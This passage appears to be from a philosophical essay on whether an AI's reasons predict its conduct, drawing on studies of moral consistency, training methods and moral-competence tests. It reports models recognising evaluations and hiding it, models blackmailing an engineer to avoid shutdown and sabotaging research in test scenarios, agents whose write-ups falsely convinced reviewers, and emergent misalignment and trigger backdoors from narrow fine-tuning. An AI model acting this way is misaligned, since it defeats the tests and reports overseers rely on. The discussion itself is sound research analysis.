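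The arbitrator is a poor comparison, because he can answer for his decision and a machine can't. Danaher's point about blame is better, but it applies to the doctor too. If she doesn't deserve blame for choosing between two patients, the hospital can tell her that instead of buying a machine. She might still feel terrible, and sparing her that is a real benefit. But her patients' families might want the decision to come from someone who felt how serious it was.

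Somebody also has to design the machine, and writing down how much weight to give each patient's interests can make a tragic choice harder to ignore. Danaher accepts this, but suggests that designers could sometimes use a system that doesn't reveal how it weighs those interests. This is hard to reconcile with his condition that people should delegate only if they are confident the system handles the moral conflict properly. He also agrees with Semler that too much delegation could weaken people's moral abilities. She accepts that delegating a tragic choice may sometimes be better, though she thinks such cases are rare. Camilla's decision isn't a clear example, because it has a right answer.

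### Would a genuine moral agent be enough?

Semler's objection to using the AI would be much weaker if the AI were a moral agent. Such an AI may be a long way off. In a podcast interview, Byford and Semler's *108. Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (2026), she said that the only way she knew for sure to develop a moral agent was to have and raise a human child. But in chapter 7 of her thesis, Semler supposes that engineers have built a moral agent without feelings, which she thinks is possible. She asks whether we should then have no preference between this machine and an equally competent human. We have no reason to prefer one of two equally good human doctors, and preferring a human to a machine just for being human looks like prejudice.

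Semler thinks it is sometimes right to be indifferent about who or what makes a moral decision. For example, Mel's car breaks down, and she asks the mechanic to move her up the queue because she needs to get home to her sick cat. The mechanic has to weigh this against her obligations to other customers. Mel needs the mechanic to consider the request properly and to be answerable for any unfair treatment, and an artificial moral agent could do both.

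Semler's other case is a military commander who must decide whether to send a soldier, Eleanor, on an operation that might kill her. An artificial commander would consider the same risks and reasons as a human one, but Semler thinks we should prefer the human. Semler assumes that a being without consciousness has no welfare or rights, so the machine would have duties to Eleanor, but she would have none to it. It also couldn't share the unit's feeling of being in danger together. And if it wrongly sent Eleanor to her death, it could believe that it had done wrong and change its behaviour, but it couldn't feel guilty.

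Semler compares it to an oil company that has caused a spill. The company can pay for the damage and improve its safety procedures, but people also want someone to feel bad. Punishing a machine would also be strange because, Semler says, it would be permissible to reprogram or destroy an artificial agent whenever that was useful, even for something it hadn't done. This would be controlling the machine more than holding it responsible.

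Philosophers disagree about how much a commander's guilt matters. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate about responsibility gaps depends on the significance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and guilt. Someone who thinks holding people responsible is mainly a way to prevent future harm may be satisfied with a commander that reliably corrects its mistakes. And if the machine were slightly more competent than the human, Eleanor might well prefer it, because she would be more likely to come home. Semler avoids this question by making the two commanders equally competent.

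The AI's moral agency might also help Fabiana less than chapter 6 suggests. If the AI were a moral agent, it could wrong her, and she could demand an apology, compensation and an acknowledgement from it. But the company would presumably have to pay the compensation, and the apology would express no felt regret. She would gain an acknowledgement from whoever actually chose her, but would otherwise rely on the company for much the same things as before.

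Semler's conclusions depend on the role. She would keep artificial agents off juries, because jurors should be the defendant's equals and subject to the same judgments. She would accept an artificial doctor for a single screening, but thinks patients may have reason to want a human for long-term treatment.

### Asking about practices instead

If the same machine could be acceptable as a mechanic but not as a juror, knowing whether it is a moral agent doesn't settle how to use it. This gives some support to Behdadi and Munthe's proposal to ask instead which practices of responsibility should include machines. The answer would depend on the value of a machine's task, the harm it might do, and the wider effects on society.

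In Fabiana's case, someone should explain the decision, hear her appeal, compensate her if the decision was wrong, and perhaps apologise. The AI could give the explanation and reconsider its decision if Fabiana produced new evidence. The company could pay the compensation, and Camilla could apologise. If Camilla had signed the letter without reading it, the company could discipline her without deciding whether the AI was a moral agent.

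These arrangements could change as machines do. Behdadi and Munthe discuss comparing machines to dogs bred and trained for particular jobs, but think children may be a better comparison for very advanced machines. Parents and teachers gradually give children more responsibility as they develop, without waiting for a day when they become moral agents.

Behdadi and Munthe also point out a "demarcation problem". Any standard that excludes machines from a practice may also exclude some people who belong in it, while a standard broad enough to include those people may let in machines that don't belong. For example, if commanders must be able to feel guilt, an army might have to dismiss a woman who has made fair decisions for 20 years but has never felt guilty about any. If it keeps her because her decisions are good, it needs another reason to reject machines. Behdadi and Munthe aren't sure how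 serious this problem is.

Their approach still requires answering some questions about what machines are like inside. If an apology is supposed to express regret, people need to know whether the machine has any before they let it apologise. But they can let it hear Fabiana's appeal without settling that, as long as they know it will change its decision when she gives it a good reason and not just because she is upset.

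## Whether a system's reasons predict what it will do next

Fabiana's employer should let an AI hear her appeal only if the employer can predict how the AI will treat arguments it hasn't seen before. The AI's past decisions are some guide, but two systems with the same record might respond to her differently if they decide for different reasons. In its calculation, the housing office simply assumed that a system's reasons help predict its future conduct.

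### A test that both systems pass

Suppose the phone company has bought an assistant and doesn't know whether it is System A, which wants to avoid misleading customers, or System B, which gives the answers raters would like. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The company tests it with 1,000 questions, and on every one the honest answer is also the one raters like. Both systems therefore have the same probability, q, of getting any question right. By Bayes' rule, after 1,000 correct answers,

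odds of A against B = odds before × q¹⁰⁰⁰ / q¹⁰⁰⁰ = odds before.

The company has learned that its assistant answers questions like these well, but it has learned nothing about which system it bought, and another 10,000 questions of the same kind wouldn't help it find out.

Now the company adds 20 questions for which the honest answer may not win approval. In one, a customer who has just signed up for a bad bundle proudly describes it and asks whether he got a good deal. Some raters like frankness and others prefer tact, so suppose System B has a 1/2 chance of answering each question honestly, independently of the others, while System A always answers honestly. System B would then answer all 20 honestly with a probability of (1/2)²⁰, so a perfect score multiplies the odds in favour of System A by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

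That figure is correct only if the 20 questions are independent. If they are all about the same bundle, System B may get them all right or all wrong together, and a clean pass then favours System A by only 2 to 1. Occasional mistakes by System A matter much less. If it gets each question right 95% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of passing all 20, and a clean pass still favours it by about 376,000 to 1. The test also compares only two systems. A third system that is honest unless a sale is worth more than £500 would pass too if no question involved a sale that large.

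Suppose the assistant then makes 100,000 decisions a year, and in 3% of them the honest choice differs from the one that would win approval. System B gets half of those 3,000 wrong, so it makes 1,500 mistakes that System A wouldn't. Its overall accuracy could still be 98.5%.

Drawing the test questions at random from real calls would help, but only if the people marking the answers don't share the raters' tastes. About 30 in every 1,000 questions would be separating cases, and System B would get about 15 of them wrong. Markers with the raters' tastes would approve of System B's answer in all 30 cases and System A's in only about 15, so the company would pick the wrong assistant.

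Reviewers do sometimes approve bad work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convince reviewers that the agents have accomplished something when they haven't. The write-ups occasionally convinced even reviewers instructed to look for exactly that type of cheating. These are one researcher's observations from using the agents, so the phone company can't use them to replace the 3% with another figure.

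### Tests that a system can recognise

The 20 extra questions help only if the assistant treats them as it would treat real calls. If System B can tell that it is taking a test, and has learned that testers reward honesty, it will answer all 1,020 questions correctly. The extra questions then don't change the odds, however cleverly the company chose them.

A system gains nearly as much from recognising most of the test as from recognising all of it. Suppose System B recognises 90% of the separating questions as test questions and answers those honestly, and guesses as before on the rest. It gets each one right with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and all 20 with a probability of about 36%. A clean pass then favours System A by less than 3 to 1, compared with a million to one if System B recognised none of the questions.

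Real models do recognise tests. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour but had realised when it was being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes translating the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 into ordinary language before the model's release. It reports cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, which someone reading only its answers could have missed.

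### Do the models have stable reasons?

A system's reasons help predict what it will do only if they stay much the same from one case to the next. If System A mentions the cheaper plan because silence would mislead the customer, it should do so whether she asks in one sentence or three, since the length of her question doesn't change whether silence would mislead her.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested this kind of stability in nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model three simulated jobs. In the first, the model monitors an industrial plant and detects a chemical leak, but has orders to wait for legal review before intervening. In the second, it works in technical support and can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already turned down an upgrade because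 of the cost. In the third, a prospective customer of a financial company asks about its data policies, and the model has the details but has been told to send people a link to the privacy policy. Each run ends in a single decision to act or not.

Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each case, keeping every morally relevant fact and every figure the same. They also wrote five levels of stakes. For the elderly customer, for example, the extra cost rises from an insignificant fee to half the monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They then added facts to make two settled versions of each case, one for each option, in which everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured that option. They ran each of the 25 combinations 20 times in both versions. This makes 3,500 trials per job, or 10,500 per model.

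In the unsettled cases, they didn't assume that either choice was right. They scored four features of the model's behaviour:

- Stability: rewording the case doesn't change how often the model acts.
- Monotonicity: as the stakes rise, the model acts more and more often, or less and less often, or just as often as before, but doesn't swing back and forth.
- Decisiveness: the model nearly always acts or nearly never does.
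- Pareto viability: in the settled cases, the model picks the option that everyone favours.

A model's decisiveness is the average of 1 − 4p(1 − p) over the levels of stakes, where p is the share of runs at each level in which the model acts. A model that acts in half the runs at every level scores 0, and one that acts in 90% of them scores 0.64. The overall score for a job is the fourth root of the product of the four feature scores, so a zero for any feature makes the overall score zero.

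No model did well on all three jobs. At one level of stakes, rewording alone changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one case. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. A good score on one job did not predict a good score on another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

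Libert and colleagues kept all the moral reasons in place and changed something else, and the verdict often changed too. This is nearly the reverse of asking whether Mary would eat asparagus without the health benefit. Where the verdict changed, concern for the customer can't fully explain what the model did.

The models weren't behaving at random, though. As the price of the upgrade rose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from recommending it in 96% of runs to 2%, as a company would hope from an assistant that cared about the customer's budget. Libert and colleagues offer two interpretations that fit their results. Either a model has an underlying policy and wording interferes with it, or it has no such policy and the wording helps produce each verdict. If the first is right, a company could hope to discover the model's reasons and use them to predict what it will do. If the second is right, there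 may be little to discover beyond a general tendency.

A system can be stable without having good reasons. Several smaller models scored close to 1 on the chemical leak because they consistently deferred to the engineer on site, however high the stakes, and also handled the settled cases correctly. On the privacy question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the details in nearly every run and scored 0.81, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction to withhold them in 85 to 90% of runs and scored 0.80. System B would also score well if raters' tastes were steady.

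A model can also make bad decisions for a stable reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to give the details even after the legal team had warned that they contained errors and the customer had said he would rather read the policy online. On the settled versions of this job, where everyone favoured the same option, it scored 0.43, meaning it picked that option about 72% of the time. Anyone who knew how heavily it weighted openness could have predicted most of its decisions, including some of the bad ones.

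These results come from three scripted cases with one decision each, and the nine models don't include the strongest ones now available. The researchers also kept the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, fixed, and tested its effect in an older scenario that tempts a model into insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 never broke the rules at any setting, but DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. An engineer could therefore make DeepSeek V3.1 ten times as likely to break the law without changing anything that might count as its reasons.

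Models can also contradict themselves within a single moral theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models moral questions framed in terms of deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), utilitarianism or virtue ethics. They asked three versions of each question, translated the answers into formal logic with the help of AI agents and human annotators, and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. The highest figure may exaggerate the problem, because the three versions brought out slightly different moral tensions and some changes of answer may have been reasonable. Translating answers into logic can also turn a difference in emphasis into a contradiction.

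Models' moral judgments also vary with who is asking. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) reports 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In each conversation, the user talked about their work for four messages without expressing any moral opinion, then asked the model to rate how wrong one act was, from 0 to 100. The researchers ran every combination of 20 professions and ten acts, such as killing, cheating and breaking the law, 30 times with each model.

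Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly varied with the user's profession. But GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points between professions, and its average rating for depriving someone of pleasure varied by 36.8. It rated lawbreaking as much less serious when the user was a community organiser than when the user was a debt collector, and with some users, including judges, it rated breaking the law as worse than killing.

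System B would do something like this if it guessed that debt collectors like to hear lawbreaking condemned. A more innocent explanation is that "breaking the law" may suggest a sit-in when an organiser mentions it and an unpaid debt when a collector does. Fourie and colleagues didn't describe particular acts of lawbreaking, so their results can't rule this out. A phone company could rule it out for its own assistant by keeping every detail of a customer's plan the same and changing only her job.

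A model may rate an action as harmful and still take it. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model often called an action harmful when asked about it, yet took that action in a test. If the phone company asks its assistant whether it is wrong to hide a cheaper plan, the answer may not show whether the assistant would hide one. Like Larry's wish for a cream soda, a model's judgment that an action is harmful may play no part in what the model does, in which case the judgment doesn't help predict its conduct.

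### Teaching refusals and teaching reasons

If reasons matter for prediction, a model that learns why an act is wrong should behave better in new situations than one that has only seen examples of good conduct. Anthropic had a practical reason to find out, because some of its models had blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

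Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave. The model initially misbehaved 22% of the time across three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first generated about 10,000 examples of an AI facing similar temptations and kept only those in which it behaved well. Training on these examples reduced the rate of misconduct to 15%. They then generated new examples with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about its role and oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only the examples of good behavior. The AI resisted temptation in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to discuss its values instead of just continuing its work. Training on the best version of the second set reduced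 the rate to about 3%.

Refusals without explanations may teach so little for the same reason that the phone company's 1,000 questions did. An AI that declines to use an engineer's affair against him might be avoiding coercion, avoiding gossip, or doing the next task on its list, and 10,000 such refusals fit all three. An explanation helps show which feature of the case matters.

Kutasov and colleagues' first set may also have failed partly because the model that wrote it was itself inclined to misbehave, whether or not it gave any reasons. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied models that learn from examples written by a "teacher" model. Removing the examples that showed an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly. For blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where having a different teacher write the responses removed the behaviour,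 but dropping the prompts did not. So the teacher seems to pass on something that nobody has managed to filter out by looking for bad conduct.

Their most striking result is harder to explain in this way. They trained the model on conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of this advice improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of reasoned refusals, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it should follow. When the researchers left this step out, the rate was 19%.

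In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, with narration explaining the characters' decisions. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the material was designed around that scenario.

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples resembling the blackmail scenario, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other.

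These results don't establish that the improved models act for the reasons they learned to give. Kutasov and colleagues use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that a user can read, and they switched off the model's longer private reasoning in these experiments. Rewriting a response to fit the constitution may also improve it in other ways, such as by making it more thorough. The lesson also seems partly tied to a particular character. Before this training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong.

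### The same code for different reasons

The closest thing to an experiment on Systems A and B is about computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. It gave misaligned answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did.

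In another version, the researchers trained a model on the same insecure code, but this time the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. This model didn't become broadly misaligned. The assistant's outputs during training were the same in both versions, but giving flawed code to a trusting programmer suggests malice or indifference, while giving it to a teacher who wants an example suggests helpfulness. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's perceived intent matters, not just the content of its outputs.

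One explanation that doesn't mention intentions accounts for only part of the result. The second model may have learned to write insecure code when a user asks for it, and none of the later questions asked for any. This explains why the second model stayed the same, but not why the first one started recommending hitmen. Explaining that requires some connection between insecure code and bad advice about husbands, and a plausible connection is that a malicious assistant would give both.

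Malice isn't the full explanation either. The models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when Betley and colleagues asked for them in the format of a computer program. A person's malice wouldn't depend on the format he was asked to answer in. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the user's message. A company that didn't know the trigger could test such a model extensively and find nothing wrong.

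### How far the lessons carry

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, looked for the opposite effect, in which narrow training makes a model better in general. They started with a small model that would help with almost anything and gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, and the idea that an AI should be subordinate to humans. They then trained versions of the model on each constitution, using a simplified form of Constitutional AI.

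Some versions were trained on many kinds of harmful request, while others were trained only on harassment or only on illegal acts. Even the least successful of the narrowly trained versions gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Their answers about ethics also differed across versions. For example, versions trained on deontological answers agreed more with statements about following moral rules whatever the consequences, and those trained on consequentialist answers agreed less.

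All four constitutions recommend much the same response to someone who asks for help with a burglary, so they differ mainly in other cases. The model with the virtue constitution was the safest after broad training, but the one with the consequentialist constitution was the safest after training on harassment alone. A developer who chose a constitution by its results on familiar cases might therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar cases. But Del Pinal and colleagues had no version that learned from bare refusals, so they didn't test whether the reasons made what the models learned carry over to other cases. Their ethics questions also measured what the models would endorse, which may differ from what the models would do.

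OpenAI's researchers had less success with a larger model. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes how they trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents, such as invented news articles and film plots, in which an AI chooses the right action. The documents also explained why the AI had avoided the alternative. The researchers trained a second copy on as many documents about AIs that choose wrongly, and a third on neither set. They then gave all three the same further training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but no safety training.

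On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were small. On more realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better than the one that had read about good ones. When the models carried out tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly.

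So including reasons in the training material isn't enough by itself. The two companies' experiments differed in many ways, any of which might explain their different results. Anthropic's documents described its own model's character in detail, whereas OpenAI's were stories about AIs in general. Anthropic also followed the documents with training aimed at harmlessness, which OpenAI deliberately left out. Even a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

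### Better tests or better motives?

A defender of output-only assessment can point out that all of this evidence is about behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues counted how often a model blackmailed someone, Libert and colleagues counted decisions, and the 20 questions that distinguish System A from System B also test outputs. On this view, the phone company only needs a better test and doesn't have to examine motives.

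Some experiments support this reply. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents chose training methods by their scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated an OpenAI experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. One open model improved in areas that the training hadn't covered, though the results on other models were much weaker. In these experiments, selecting for good scores or rewarding good behaviour was sometimes enough to produce good behaviour elsewhere. (A method that the agents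 chose for its scores could still involve teaching reasons, so this doesn't show that reasons are useless.)

The reply is right that a consequentialist doesn't have to value motives for their own sake, but she needs some idea of a system's possible reasons to design the better test. The company wrote the question about the proud customer because it suspected that its assistant might be seeking approval. Someone who has guessed the reason behind a serious failure might find it in an afternoon. Without any such suspicion, the company would have to sample widely, and if the failure occurs once in 100,000 decisions, it would need about 300,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

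A behaviourist can accept this too. She can treat "it wants approval" as a short description of how the assistant's answers vary with raters' tastes, and use it to choose questions without believing in anything further. The description is useful because, unlike a list of past answers, it covers cases nobody has tried yet.

The reasons that make a system predictable don't have to be good, so predictability doesn't support Kant's complaint about the shopkeeper. If the company knows that System B follows raters' tastes, and knows those tastes well, it can predict what System B will do and correct it where necessary. The company might even find System B easier to manage than an honest assistant like Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept disclosing details that the customer didn't want.

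Adding more test questions helps little when a system can recognise them, as the calculation with 90% recognition showed, unless the company can make them look like ordinary calls. The company could instead check a sample of real calls afterwards and refund any customers the assistant had misled. An army can't correct a mistake afterwards for the man in the doorway, so it has more reason to want evidence of how its weapon decides before sending the weapon into the town.

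## Whether a system's reasons can be found out

If an army asks how its weapon decides, the manufacturer might reply that officers can't see their soldiers' motives either. It could argue that if conduct is enough evidence about a soldier, it is unfair to demand more of a machine.

### The argument from other minds

The manufacturer is relying on the problem of other minds, which is that each of us knows at most one mind from the inside and has to infer the rest. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, uses this problem against Johnson, who thinks that a moral agent must have mental states that cause its behaviour. We can't read a person's intentions from her brain, so we attribute intentions to her based on outward cues. If moral agency required verified inner states, people would fail the test too. Since any acceptable theory has to count people as moral agents, Tollon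 concludes that it can't require such states. He prefers functional criteria adapted from Floridi and Sanders.

Tollon moves too quickly from what we can verify to what moral agency requires. Johnson requires an agent to have certain states, not to prove that it has them. Children had biological fathers long before anyone could test for paternity. Similarly, if people have intentions, they meet Johnson's condition whether or not anyone can show it. Tollon's premises support the weaker conclusion that anyone who applies the condition has to settle for evidence short of proof, and should do so for people and machines alike. Tollon allows that inner states may play some part in deciding who is a moral agent, and that more precise neuroscience might one day give us access to them.

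Danaher makes the best-known argument of this kind, which he calls "ethical behaviourism", in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). It is about who deserves moral concern rather than who acts well. He argues that if a robot behaves roughly as a being with significant moral status does, we should give the robot the same status. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes the underlying principle, which is that if we give a being rights because of how it behaves, and a robot behaves like it, we must either give the robot the same rights or reconsider whether the behaviour was a good enough reason.

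One could extend the principle to motives. If we call a clerk honest because she tells customers about cheaper plans, we must either call an AI phone assistant honest for doing the same or admit that we had other reasons for calling the clerk honest. Critics can admit this, because we know a good deal about the clerk besides her conduct.

### What else we know about people

The clerk has a human brain and grew up among people. Anyone who has cared about a stranger knows that at least one human brain can produce such concern, which is some reason to think that hers can too. The same inference doesn't apply to a phone assistant, because it has no such brain. Something quite unlike a brain might also produce concern, but the case for thinking the assistant has it must rest more heavily on its good conduct.

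Even among people, shared biology doesn't show why someone acted. Kant's shopkeeper has the same kind of brain as an honest man, which suggests that he can act for moral reasons, but not that he did so when he served the child. To find that out, we would watch what he did when a fair price cost him something. A machine doesn't share our biology, so its conduct has to show both whether it can act for moral reasons and whether it did.

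A language model's conduct is also unusually hard to interpret. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, argues that Danaher's theory is strongest when it relies on inference to the best explanation, in which we credit someone with a mental state because it explains her behaviour better than the alternatives do. If a small child who can't yet read brings her blanket to a crying friend, there are few plausible explanations other than concern. But a language model's statement that it would hate to mislead a customer has an obvious alternative explanation, which is that its training text contains many sentences in which people say such things, and raters liked them. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* makes a similar point about moral arguments. Training rewards answers that mention rights and universal principles, so a model can learn to produce them without adopting any principles.

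A model trained by imitation would probably show the usual signs of having moral reasons whether or not it had them, so those signs are weak evidence. But being trained this way doesn't prove that a model has no moral reasons.

Developers can, however, get evidence about a model that nobody can get about a clerk. They can replay a conversation a thousand times with one fact changed, record every number inside the model while it answers, and alter some of those numbers to see what happens. Nobody can make the clerk forget a customer and then meet her again when she has a different accent. Using this evidence is fair to the model, just as using an X-ray is fair to a patient even though doctors 150 years ago couldn't have taken one.

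Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour if a scanner can observe it, as *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* explains. By the same standard, the activity inside a language model is behaviour, so an ethical behaviourist can look inside System B without giving up the theory. Danaher's view therefore doesn't support assessing a system by its outputs alone.

We can also learn a lot about people's reasons without a brain scanner. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send them pairs of matching CVs under different names. If the CVs with one name get more interviews, the name made a difference, whatever the employers say and perhaps whatever they believe. The researchers observe only the employers' conduct, but they choose what to vary in order to find out the reasons for it.

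### Changing one feature at a time

Haas and colleagues propose something similar for language models in a February 2026 paper in *Nature*. They want evidence of moral competence, not just moral performance, before anyone relies on a model for tasks such as allocating organ transplants. The main obstacle, the facsimile problem, is that a copy of moral reasoning can look like the real thing.

Familiar test questions can't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or repeated one from its training data. According to the UAB Reporter, models have already seen the moral questions that human experts devised, along with commentary on the answers. Researchers also wrote many of those questions to expose human biases, which models may not share. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what people want to hear. One of their cases, on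 which a model has probably seen little advice, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

They also want testers to vary the details of each case, because many considerations can bear on a moral question and their importance depends on context. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party. A competent model should take the party into account, but not whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

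The phone company could test its assistant this way. It might write a case in which a customer asks about her plan, then vary whether the cheaper plan includes enough data for her and whether she calls on a Monday or a Tuesday. That gives four versions, and the company runs each of them 100 times. Here are some invented results:

| Times the assistant recommends the cheaper plan | Monday | Tuesday |
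|---|---|---|
| It has enough data for her | 96 | 94 |
| It has too little data for her | 5 | 3 |

Changing the amount of data changes the result by 91 percentage points, and changing the day changes it by 2. So the assistant's advice depends on whether the plan suits her, or on something correlated with that.

Raters presumably also approve of assistants that recommend suitable plans, so System B could produce the same table. The company would have to vary their approval too, as it did with the customer who was proud of his bad bundle.

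A tester can't change each feature once and add up the effects, because one feature can change the effect of another. A surprise party, for example, can make a deception acceptable. The features therefore have to be tested in combination, and the number of versions grows quickly. Ten features with two settings each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, and 20 runs of each would take 20,480 conversations, which is practical with a phone assistant but not with a clerk.

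Testers also need to vary the form of the question. Haas and colleagues mention a case in which models gave different, even opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they wrote a brief reply or picked from a list. They call this "model brittleness", and the paraphrase experiments with the chemical leak and the elderly customer had similar results. A tester who used only multiple-choice questions might mistake an effect of the format for a moral view.

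Someone has to decide which features are morally relevant, and people disagree about this, partly because their cultures differ. Haas and colleagues call this the problem of pluralism, and no experimental design can remove it. The day of the week rarely affects whether a lie is wrong, but it matters a great deal if you ask an observant Jewish colleague to work on a Saturday. Haas and colleagues suggest that we may need a global effort to write tests for particular cultures. Such tests could show whether a model responds to what a community considers relevant, though not whether the community is right.

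May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, although future ones might. He also said that no tests for it exist yet. If so, the evidence supports only the more cautious claim that nobody has shown current systems have it.

### What tests of moral reasoning have found

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published from 2020 to 2025, that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. Most of the papers concentrated on verdicts. Most also used cases in which the writer had already picked out the morally relevant features, and most assumed a single right verdict, even where reasonable people disagree.

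Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to test more of the process in *Discerning What Matters*. For each case, they asked six models and some ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features, say how important each one is, explain why it matters, reach an overall judgment, and say what further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared the responses in pairs, without an answer key.

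The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. The second experiment used 12 new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models were significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered, and two were worse at judging how much it mattered. All six still did about as well as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers, added for this experiment, did no better than anyone else.

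The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues gave each system a score, β, relative to the human responses, from which one can calculate how often raters would prefer it:

P(raters prefer the model) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features fell from 0.14 in the first experiment, which used published cases, to −0.35 in the second, which used new ones. These scores imply that raters would have preferred its answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The raters didn't agree very strongly with each other. On average, 73% of them sided with the majority on a given comparison, compared with about 64% if groups of eight had chosen at random.

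The second experiment also changed several things at once. The cases were new, they contained irrelevant details, the wording was more neutral, and most of the raters were British instead of North American. GPT-4o, which did reasonably well, had helped to rewrite the cases. The results show that a model can do well on standard cases and less well on others, but they don't show that irrelevant details were the cause.

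A later test better isolates the effect of irrelevant details. In the essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar, one of Kilov's co-authors, describes how his group selected 1,000 cases from more than 4,000 and asked models to identify the relevant features of each. The group then added distractions to the same cases, including irrelevant details and a surrounding chat transcript, and asked again. The distractions made little difference to what capable models picked out, though they badly confused a very small one. Lazar thinks this part of moral competence looks nearly solved for short written cases, unless the test is too easy to tell good models apart. He also points out that someone who has reduced a real situation to a few hundred words has already made most of the decisions about what matters.

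Low scores can also come from a poor marking scheme. Zhu and Lazar found that leading models' checklists covered most of the philosophers' points. In 100 cases chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unusual points, they counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. (These totals combine results for 11 models, so a philosopher's point can count more than once.) Also, 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule about how general a criterion should be. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores for free-form answers by an average of 18.4 points.

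So the models know a great deal about what matters morally. The original study, *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026), reported that scores on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't predict how well models did at this, which suggests that it is at least partly a separate skill. It also found that models favoured certain moral theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, possibly as a side effect of training.

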